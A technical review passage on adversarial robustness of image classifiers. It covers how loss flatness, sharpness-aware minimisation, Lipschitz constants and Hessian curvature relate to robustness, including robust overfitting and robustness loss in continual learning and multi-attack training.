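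### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

Flat minima look better in comparisons at a fixed budget. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measured how much the robust loss changes when the weights move. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a flatter robust loss went with a lower robust loss on test images. Several popular variants of adversarial training improved both flatness and robust test loss, as did methods that act only on the weights, such as weight decay and clipping.

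This makes flatness a plausible diagnostic for robust overfitting, in which robustness starts to fall on test images while still improving on training images. But part of the relationship may arise only because larger scores can raise both quantities without changing any decision.

Adversarial weight perturbation, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), builds the search for flat regions into adversarial training. As *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes it, the method first changes the images to raise the loss, as in ordinary adversarial training, and then moves the weights a limited distance in a direction that raises the loss on those images. The training update uses the loss at the displaced weights, which pushes the network towards regions where nearby weights don't give a much higher loss.

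Adding weight perturbation to ordinary adversarial training improves robustness modestly. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 79.5 to 80.1 per cent for networks trained with a per-pixel limit on input perturbations, and from 84.8 to 86.3 per cent for those trained with a Euclidean limit. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points with the per-pixel limit and rose by 0.5 points with the Euclidean limit.

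*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) varied the size of weight perturbations and found that small ones slightly improved the best robust accuracy, while large ones reduced it significantly. It attributes most of the method's benefit to reducing robust overfitting, and suggests that a network has to use capacity to resist large perturbations. Stutz and colleagues also note that the original work had judged flatness only by eye, so it was unclear how much flatness had improved.

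### Seeking flat minima without adversarial examples

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) offers a cleaner test, because it searches for flat minima using only unaltered images. It computes each gradient at a point uphill in weight space, at a distance called the radius, ρ. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that SAM improved robustness over standard training without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The comparison above comes from a larger 2024 follow-up by the same researchers and others.

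Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs and attacked it with AutoAttack, changing each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 32/255, or about 0.125. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
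| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training (Euclidean) | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM raised robust accuracy by up to 20 points on CIFAR-10 and more than doubled it on CIFAR-100, without lowering clean accuracy. The attack was AutoAttack, so these gains are unlikely to come from gradients too small for the attack to follow.

The improvement was smaller in other architectures, at 2.4 points in a wide residual network and 2.9 in a vision transformer. The paper gives both 47.8 and 57.8 per cent for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, so its individual figures need some caution. In a text classifier, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 22.7 to 17.1 per cent and that of another from 84.1 to 74.5 per cent.

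The image attacks in the table are small, since the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change nearly 14 times as large. SAM seems to move decision boundaries a short distance away from the images, and adversarial training moves them much further. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training with a Euclidean limit of only 16/255 reached 57.9 per cent robust accuracy and 74.3 per cent clean accuracy. SAM's robust accuracy at ρ = 0.4 was less than half as high.

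Zhang and colleagues don't report the Hessian, so their results alone can't show that flatness caused the improvement. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) does report its top eigenvalue for two architectures trained on CIFAR-100. A larger ρ generally went with a smaller eigenvalue across nearly all the learning rates and batch sizes tested. But MacDonald and colleagues found that SAM also lowers the input Jacobian norm, which could improve robustness by itself.

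Zhang and colleagues' own theory relies on features instead of curvature. It considers a linear classifier whose input has one strong feature and n weak ones. The strong feature matches the label with probability p, and a small attack can't reverse its sign. Each weak feature is noisy and leans towards the correct label by only a small amount η. Standard training gives the strong feature a weight, relative to the total weight on the weak ones, of

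(ln p − ln(1 − p)) / (2nη).

Adversarial training with budget ε replaces η with η − ε, so a budget of half η doubles the strong feature's relative weight. SAM with a small radius ε multiplies that weight by about 1 + ⅔ε². If η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the weight, while SAM increases it by about 0.2 per cent. The two values of ε aren't directly comparable, because adversarial training perturbs inputs and SAM perturbs parameters, but the calculation fits the experimental finding that SAM also improves robustness, though much less than adversarial training does.

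### When a weight change imitates an input change

A simple piece of algebra suggests why resistance to weight changes might carry over to inputs. Let W be the weight matrix of the first layer. Changing the input x by δ, or the weights by Δ, produces

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ  and  (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx.

Changing a layer's input x by δ has the same effect on later layers as changing its weights W by Δ if Δx = Wδ. For any non-zero x, the smallest such weight change is Δ = (Wδ)xᵀ/‖x‖², whose size is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖.

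For example, let W = diag(2, 1), x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.5, 0). The altered input gives W(x + δ) = (7, 4). The matching weight change Δ has top row (0.12, 0.16), zeros below, and size 0.2, and (W + Δ)x is also (7, 4). If the loss on this input stays low for every first-layer weight change up to a given size, it also stays low for every input change whose matching Δ is no larger.

The argument covers only input changes up to a certain size, because matching an input change of length ‖δ‖ can require a weight change as large as ‖W‖·‖δ‖/‖x‖. If ‖W‖ is 20, ‖x‖ is 10, and the loss is flat within 0.05 of the weights, the argument covers input changes up to 0.025. Larger first-layer weights lower this limit, so it depends on the layer's Lipschitz constant as well as on flatness.

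It also treats one input at a time, whereas sharpness comes from the average loss over many inputs with the same Δ for all of them. Suppose a layer has a single weight w, and an attacker changes one input from 1 to 1.5 and another from 2 to 1.5. The first change has the same effect as raising w by half and the second has the same effect as lowering it by a quarter, so no single change to w can reproduce both. Averaging also obscures individual failures. If the loss on one of 50,000 images rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.0001.

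Convolutional layers cause a further problem because they apply the same filter at every position. An attacker can change one corner of an image, but changing the filter affects the whole image, so there may be no matching Δ. Most of the image networks in the experiments above are convolutional. For them the algebra offers only intuition, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

Some weight changes have no matching input change. If one input number feeds two hidden units with equal weights, any input change moves both units together, but a weight change can raise one and lower the other. The loss may be highly curved along the direction that moves the units apart, but an attacker who can change only the input can't exploit that curvature. High sharpness therefore doesn't imply vulnerability, even in a network where the first-layer argument holds.

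### Flat, confident and wrong

*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) applies the weight-input argument to the last layer, which is fully connected in most classifiers. The earlier layers turn an input x into features φ(x), and the last layer multiplies these by its weights w. If the features have Lipschitz constant L and length at least r, an input change of length δ has the same effect as a relative change of at most Lδ/r in the last layer's weights.

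Their measure, relative sharpness, is

κ = ‖w‖² · trace of the last layer's Hessian.

The factor ‖w‖² corrects for rescaling between layers. For a network at a minimum of the loss on the example in question, they proved that the loss rises by at most

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³),

where km is the number of weights in the last layer. In the left-hand term, doubling L does as much harm as quadrupling κ, so flatness in the last layer can't make up for features that react violently to the input.

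The other term makes the bound very loose. With δ = 0.1, r = 5, κ = 1 and a last layer of 5,120 weights, as in a ResNet18 with ten classes, the two terms are 0.0002 and 0.0017 if L = 1. If L = 10, they are 0.02 and about 1,700. Walter and colleagues don't present the result as a practical guarantee.

For cross-entropy, relative sharpness equals ‖w‖²‖φ(x)‖² times the sum of p(1 − p) over the class probabilities p, so it falls towards zero as the network becomes confident. To test its effect, Walter and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They then tracked the loss along a deliberately weak PGD attack that changed each image by at most 0.025 in Euclidean length. With larger factors, the loss was flatter and rose much less during the attack.

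However, scaling a last layer that has no bias does not change the network's decisions, so the same set of images could still fool it. When the layer was scaled by a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for part of the attack and then rose sharply. The flat region was wider around images where sharpness was lower, but it was still too narrow to prevent wrong predictions.

In a stronger attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, relative sharpness first rose to a peak and then dropped almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The peak came at the decision boundary, where the network was least certain. Beyond it, the altered images landed in regions where the network was confident and wrong, which Walter and colleagues call the "Uncanny Valley". They found the same behaviour in four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

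Flatness in the weights protects more directly against changes to the weights than against changes to the input. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that fine-tuning usually keeps a model's weights inside the flat region around its pre-trained solution, so local flatness is often enough. Local flatness gives less protection against an attacker searching for a bad input, who has no reason to stay nearby.

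## Robustness measured over sequential training

Most of the evidence so far compares networks that differ in batch size, optimiser, width or training method. To learn whether a network becomes easier to attack as training continues, researchers have to attack the same network repeatedly, whether after successive epochs, after successive tasks, or each time they train it against a new type of attack. Several groups have done this and found large losses of robustness, but few also measured the Lipschitz constant or the Hessian norm.

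### Robust overfitting within one run

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training. Stopping training early avoids much of this fall but doesn't explain why it happens.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced robust overfitting to the hardest training images. They ranked images by their average loss under attack over all epochs. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They then trained ResNet18 networks for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest images, using PGD with a per-pixel limit of 8/255. Robust overfitting was absent with the easiest images, clear with the random ones and worse with the hardest.

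On the full training set, the network fitted the easy images first. Later, the loss on the hard images fell fastest while robust test error rose.

Liu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that rises as the network fits its adversarial examples more closely. Their theorem covers a network with one output between −1 and 1 that learns noisy labels of −1 or 1. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise, and C the mean squared error on the adversarial training examples. Suppose an attacker can move the output by at least h in either direction at every training input. Moving it away from the label adds at least h² to the squared error, so the error on the unaltered inputs is at most C − h². The quantity

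γ = σ² + h² − C

is therefore the least amount by which the network's error on its clean training data lies below the noise level. An error below that level means the network has memorised some of the noise. If γ is positive and the network has many more weights than training examples or input dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least about

(γ/128) · √(nm / (b · c · log(4WJ/γ))).

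Here n is the number of examples, m the number of input dimensions and b the number of weights. W limits how far apart two settings of the weights can be, and J limits how fast the output changes as the weights change. If σ² + h² is 0.5 and training lowers C from 0.3 to 0.1, γ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and the bound slightly more than doubles.

The constant c comes from the main assumption about the data, isoperimetry, which requires any function with a small Lipschitz constant to stay close to its average on nearly all inputs. The data may be a mixture of several such distributions, but the theorem assumes that all the training examples come from one of them.

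The theorem's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is far too low to explain what happens in a real network. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18 with about 11 million weights, the bound is at most 0.013γ if c is 1, even without the logarithm, which usually lowers it further. Since γ can't exceed 2, the bound is at most about 0.03. It could rise at every epoch without requiring the actual constant to change.

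Liu and colleagues used power iteration to estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table gives this estimate after training with each of three per-pixel attack limits.

| Training images | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 59,100 | 60,600 | 145,400 |
| Random 10,000 | 289,800 | 799,600 | 936,300 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 724,200 | 1,176,000 | 5,672,400 |

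At the largest limit, the bound was 39 times as high for the hardest images as for the easiest. With Euclidean limits, it was 18 to 27 times as high, although raising the limit did not consistently raise the bound.

The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rose throughout training in all three groups, and much faster with the hard images than with the easy ones. Because it rose even with the easiest images, where robust test accuracy did not deteriorate, a rising upper bound is not a reliable sign of robust overfitting. The actual constant lies between a tiny lower bound and an enormous upper bound, and may have changed differently from either.

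The success of some remedies supports the explanation based on hard images. Liu and colleagues found that methods which reduce robust overfitting avoid fitting these images exactly, either by attacking them less strongly during training or by softening their targets. In a fast form of adversarial training, they mixed each label with a running average of the network's predictions. This raised a wide residual network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5 per cent, with the method they built on, to 51.2 per cent. Softer targets also change the margins, so the improvement doesn't show that a lower Lipschitz constant was responsible.

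### Small replay buffers

Rehearsal is a common way to limit forgetting in continual learning. It keeps a small buffer of images from earlier tasks and mixes them with the new training data. The network trains on the same few old images repeatedly and may overfit them.

In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) studied a network that learned CIFAR-10 as five successive tasks, with a buffer of earlier images replayed during training. After each task, they moved images from the first task along a random direction and along the direction of an FGSM attack, and plotted where the network still classified them correctly. As the network learned later tasks, this region tightened around images in the buffer and eroded around images outside it.

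Bonicelli and colleagues also compared networks with buffers of different sizes. Those with smaller buffers had larger estimated Lipschitz constants and lower accuracy under attack. The constant is plotted on a scale marked from 0.55 to 0.59, and the accuracy on one marked from 30 to 50 per cent. If the margins stayed the same, a rise across that whole marked range of the constant would shrink the certified radius by only 7 per cent, which is unlikely to lower accuracy by many points.

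Ordinary forgetting could explain more of the difference. On CIFAR-100, DER++, one of the rehearsal methods tested, reached 52.1 per cent clean accuracy with a buffer of 2,000 images but only 37.1 per cent with 500. A small buffer could therefore lower robust accuracy even if the network became no steeper. The comparison is also between networks with different buffers, so it doesn't show how one network changes over time.

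To counter the overfitting, Bonicelli and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, which they call Lipschitz-driven rehearsal, or LiDER:

(α/K) · Σ |λ_k − c_k| + (β/K) · Σ |λ_k|.

K is the number of layers, and λ_k is an estimate of the squared spectral norm of layer k. The left-hand term keeps each layer near its target c_k, which the network learns during training, and the right-hand term pushes all the estimates towards zero. The coefficients α and β set the strengths of the two terms.

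λ_k is computed from the layer's inputs and outputs on a batch of buffer images, after these features are rescaled to unit length. This makes λ_k a questionable substitute for a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU layer without biases by 10 also multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 10, but leaves the rescaled features, and therefore λ_k, unchanged. λ_k is largest when all the images in the batch produce the same features, so the penalty may work partly by keeping the features of different images apart.

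The penalty raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on a subset of ImageNet and 4.4 on photographs of birds across several rehearsal methods. Applying it to images from the current task instead of the buffer was generally less effective. On CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 500 images, penalizing current-task images lowered the accuracy of DER++ from 37.1 to 34.8 per cent, while penalizing buffered images raised it to 39.3.

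The evidence on robustness is more limited. When the network trained with the penalty, plots showed that the region of correct answers around buffer images from the first task shrank very little over later tasks. These plots cover only two directions around each image, so a stronger attack could find a smaller image change that causes a wrong answer.

### Remembering a task but losing its robustness

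A network can keep all of its accuracy on an old task and still become easier to attack on it. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights (1, 0) and decides by the sign of its output. At the input (1, 0) from the old task, the output is 1 and the decision boundary is 1 away. If training on a new task changes the weights to (1, 5), the output at that input is still 1, but the boundary is only 1/√26, or about 0.2, away.

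*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method to prevent this, called double gradient projection (DGP). The network is first trained with a defence that smooths it, such as a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. When the network learns a new task, DGP removes the part of each weight update that would undo the smoothing on earlier tasks.

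An earlier method, gradient projection memory (GPM), already protects the network's outputs. If X_l holds the inputs to layer l for a sample of old data, GPM restricts the change in the layer's weights, ΔW, so that approximately

X_l ΔW = 0.

The layer then gives the same output on the old data. In the linear example, the change (0, 5) satisfies this condition, so GPM would allow it. DGP also requires

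(∂X_l/∂X) ΔW = 0,

where X is the original input to the network. This keeps the slope of the layer's output unchanged as well. In the first layer, X_l is X itself and its derivative is the identity matrix, so the condition allows no change at all. Ru and colleagues therefore gave every task its own first layer, in their own method and in the ones they compared it with.

Enforcing both conditions exactly would leave little room to learn, so DGP protects only the most important directions in the old data. To save computation, it preserves the sum of each output's derivatives over all input values rather than each derivative separately.

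Ru and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks in sequence and attacked them on all the tasks learned so far. The table shows average accuracy after the tenth task, with the input-gradient penalty as the defence. Permuted MNIST shuffles the digits' pixels differently for each task. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, and GEM uses stored examples to adjust each update. The survival columns show the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack, calculated as robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

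| Method | MNIST clean | MNIST AutoAttack | MNIST survival | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 36.8% | 14.1% | 38% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 53% |
| EWC | 84.9% | 39.4% | 46% | 30.5% | 12.6% | 41% |
| GEM | 96.4% | 12.1% | 13% | 47.7% | 21.2% | 44% |
| GPM | 97.2% | 70.4% | 72% | 53.7% | 34.4% | 64% |
| DGP | 97.6% | 81.6% | 84% | 48.0% | 36.6% | 76% |

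Forgetting alone does not explain the loss of robustness, since networks that retain earlier tasks about equally well can differ greatly in robustness. On MNIST, GEM and DGP differ by only 1.2 points in clean accuracy but by 69.5 points under AutoAttack. Between learning each earlier task and finishing the last one, GEM's clean accuracy on that earlier task fell by an average of 1 point, while its robust accuracy fell by an average of 73 points.

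Forgetting still matters for plain SGD, whose clean accuracy on earlier MNIST tasks fell by 66 percentage points. Studies of robustness over several tasks should therefore report the survival rate as well as robust accuracy, because both forgetting and reduced robustness lower robust accuracy.

GEM's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Under PGD, it kept 75.5 per cent accuracy on the same MNIST tasks and seemed to have lost only 9 points on earlier ones. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 12.1 per cent, even though the per-pixel limit was 20/255 for AutoAttack and apparently 40/255 for PGD. With PGD alone, GEM would have appeared to preserve robustness well.

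Ru and colleagues limited AutoAttack perturbations to 2/255 on CIFAR-100, a quarter of the usual size, because at larger sizes every method lost much of its robustness after two or three new tasks. Their FGSM results on CIFAR-100 are hard to believe, since accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy for every method. DGP makes the network somewhat less able to learn, as its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is nearly 6 points below GPM's.

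To check that DGP stabilised the network, they compared the input gradients of images from the first task with the gradients of the same images after each later task. The two stayed more similar under DGP than under the other methods. Their measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the gradients, ignores length, so it can't show whether the network became steeper. If every gradient became ten times as long without changing direction, the similarity would still be 1.

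### Older tasks and newer ones

In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on a sequence of tasks were easier to attack on older tasks than on recent ones. They tested a range of continual-learning methods on MNIST using FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

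In the best networks, forgetting can't explain much of the increased vulnerability on old tasks. A method that replays artificial images of old digits averaged 99.5 per cent clean accuracy over five tasks, so its accuracy on each task was at least 97.5 per cent. If the pattern held for this method too, the network became easier to attack on old tasks that it still performed almost perfectly.

The result needs confirmation on harder images. Each task contained different digits, so some tasks may have been easier to attack from the start. The tables are also confusing, because figures labelled as reductions in accuracy are 0.0 per cent for attacks described in the text as effective. Khan and colleagues did not track the networks' Lipschitz constants or curvature, so the experiments do not show why the older tasks were more vulnerable.

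### Training against one attack after another

The attacks can change while the data stay the same. For example, someone may train a classifier to resist small Euclidean changes, later discover an attack that bends the image or shifts its colours, and fine-tune the classifier to resist that too.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 100 epochs against attacks with a Euclidean-norm limit, then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs against each of three other attack types in turn: spatial distortions (StAdv), changes with a per-pixel limit, and colour changes (ReColor). In the runs below, the network trained only on the newest attack at each stage.

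| Newest attack | Penalty | Clean | Euclidean | StAdv | Per-pixel | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | no | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Euclidean | yes | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% |
| StAdv | no | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| StAdv | yes | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% |
| Per-pixel | no | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Per-pixel | yes | 88.7% | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% |
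| ReColor | no | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |
| ReColor | yes | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% |

Without the penalty, training against per-pixel attacks cut accuracy under StAdv from 54.5 to 11.2 per cent. Clean accuracy rose by 7 points at the same time, so the drop reflects a loss of robustness to StAdv rather than a general loss of accuracy.

Accuracy under Euclidean attacks fell from 69.7 to 45.5 per cent after training on StAdv, then recovered to 70.5 per cent after training on per-pixel attacks, although the network saw no Euclidean attacks in that stage. Accuracy probably recovered because resisting per-pixel and Euclidean attacks requires similar features, while resisting StAdv requires different ones. A Lipschitz constant that only kept growing couldn't explain the recovery.

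### Limiting how far attacks move the scores

The penalty that Dai and colleagues used comes from a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. For each image x, let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the largest distances that the two attacks can move its list of scores. If the loss changes by at most M times the change in the scores, the difference between the average losses is at most

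M · average of (d₁ + d₂) + a sampling term,

and the sampling term shrinks as the number of images grows. If M is √2 and the attacks move the scores by 0.4 and 0.6 on average, the losses can differ by at most 1.41 plus the sampling term. The same reasoning limits the difference between a network's clean loss and its loss under the worse of two attacks. The theorem assumes a loss with an upper limit, which the error rate has but cross-entropy lacks.

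For a Euclidean attack of size ε, the distance d is at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant. The penalty, called adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, adds the average of d for the current attack to the training loss, which discourages steepness in the directions that attack can exploit. Dai and colleagues report an experiment that supports the link between this sensitivity and the gap in performance between attacks.

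Accuracy under attack improved with the penalty, so the network can't have reduced the penalty only by shrinking all its scores, which would not have made it more robust. After the initial training on Euclidean attacks, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv, which had not been used in training, from 2.1 to 48.2 per cent.

The penalty slowed the loss of robustness but didn't stop it. After the last stage, the share of images still classified correctly under all four attacks was 19.2 per cent with the penalty and 2.5 per cent without it. Replaying earlier attacks during fine-tuning raised the share to 29.4 per cent alone and 34.9 per cent with the penalty. Training on the most damaging known attack for each image reached 36.0 per cent without any penalty, but the last stage took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for replay with the penalty.

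Dai and colleagues also tried penalising the network's response to random noise instead of attacks, which takes less computation. In initial training, this helped against unfamiliar attacks. Uniform noise raised accuracy under StAdv from 0.8 to 26.2 per cent, while accuracy under the Euclidean attack fell from 70.0 to 66.7 per cent. During fine-tuning, however, the noise penalty lowered combined robustness for many pairs of attacks, whereas the adversarial penalty usually raised it.

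### Why fine-tuning on successive attacks can fail

A wider set of attacks gave a similar result. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist per-pixel attacks and fine-tuned it on a series of attacks, for three epochs each. After each round, they measured the change in its robust accuracy under every attack in the series. The changes summed to −0.355, so the losses outweighed the gains.

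Training on attacks with a limit on the size of the change improved robustness to most other attacks, such as simulated snow or blur, but training on most of those other attacks reduced robustness to the size-limited ones. Fine-tuning on the Pixel attack even reduced robustness to Pixel itself.

Wang and colleagues explain the failure with an inequality that involves curvature. Let g be the gradient of the robust loss averaged over an old attack and a new one, ψ the angle between g and the gradient for the new attack alone, and λ the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the averaged loss. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance Δ against the new attack's gradient, the average loss changes by at most about

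−‖g‖ · Δ · cos ψ + ½λΔ².

This limit is negative if Δ is less than 2‖g‖ cos ψ / λ, so a move shorter than that should lower the average loss. A longer move may also lower it, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. With ‖g‖ = 1 and cos ψ = 0.5, the guarantee covers moves shorter than 0.05 when λ is 20, but only those shorter than 0.0125 when λ is 80. If the two gradients are at right angles or point in opposing directions, the formula doesn't guarantee a lower loss for a move of any length.

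This resembles the earlier estimate of forgetting, except that λ here is the sharpness of a robust loss instead of a clean one. Wang and colleagues identify the distance the weights travel as the main cause of the failure. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, since high curvature or conflicting gradients would have the same effect. Distinguishing between these causes would require measuring λ, ψ and Δ during the failed runs.

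Their method chooses one attack at each training step, favouring attacks that have recently improved overall robustness while still sampling those used less often. Frequent switching stops the weights from drifting too far towards any one attack. They report better overall robustness than earlier methods, with little computation. This fits their explanation, but it would also be expected if the network just needed regular training on each attack.

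### Steepness, curvature and attacks in one run

None of these experiments tracks the Lipschitz constant, the Hessian norm and accuracy under a strong attack through the same training run. Bonicelli and colleagues come closest, but they examined the three subjects in separate comparisons. They found that LiDER, a penalty intended to make a network less sensitive to its input, also flattened the loss, lowering the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and making two rehearsal methods less sensitive to noise in the weights.

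However, the sum of the eigenvalues can fall while the spectral norm rises. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a thousand others are each 0.1, the sum is 200. If the largest grows to 120 and the others shrink to 0.03, the sum falls to 150 even though the loss has become sharper in its steepest direction.

The GEM networks on Permuted MNIST would be good for studying these measures together, because their clean accuracy on old tasks hardly changed while their robustness collapsed. After each task, one could record the margins, local Lipschitz constants and Hessian norm on a fixed set of old images, and attack the same images with AutoAttack. If the networks failed because they became steeper, their local Lipschitz constants should grow faster than their margins before accuracy under attack falls. If the Hessian norm rose while the ratio of Lipschitz constant to margin stayed the same, the Hessian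 norm would be a poor warning of the collapse.
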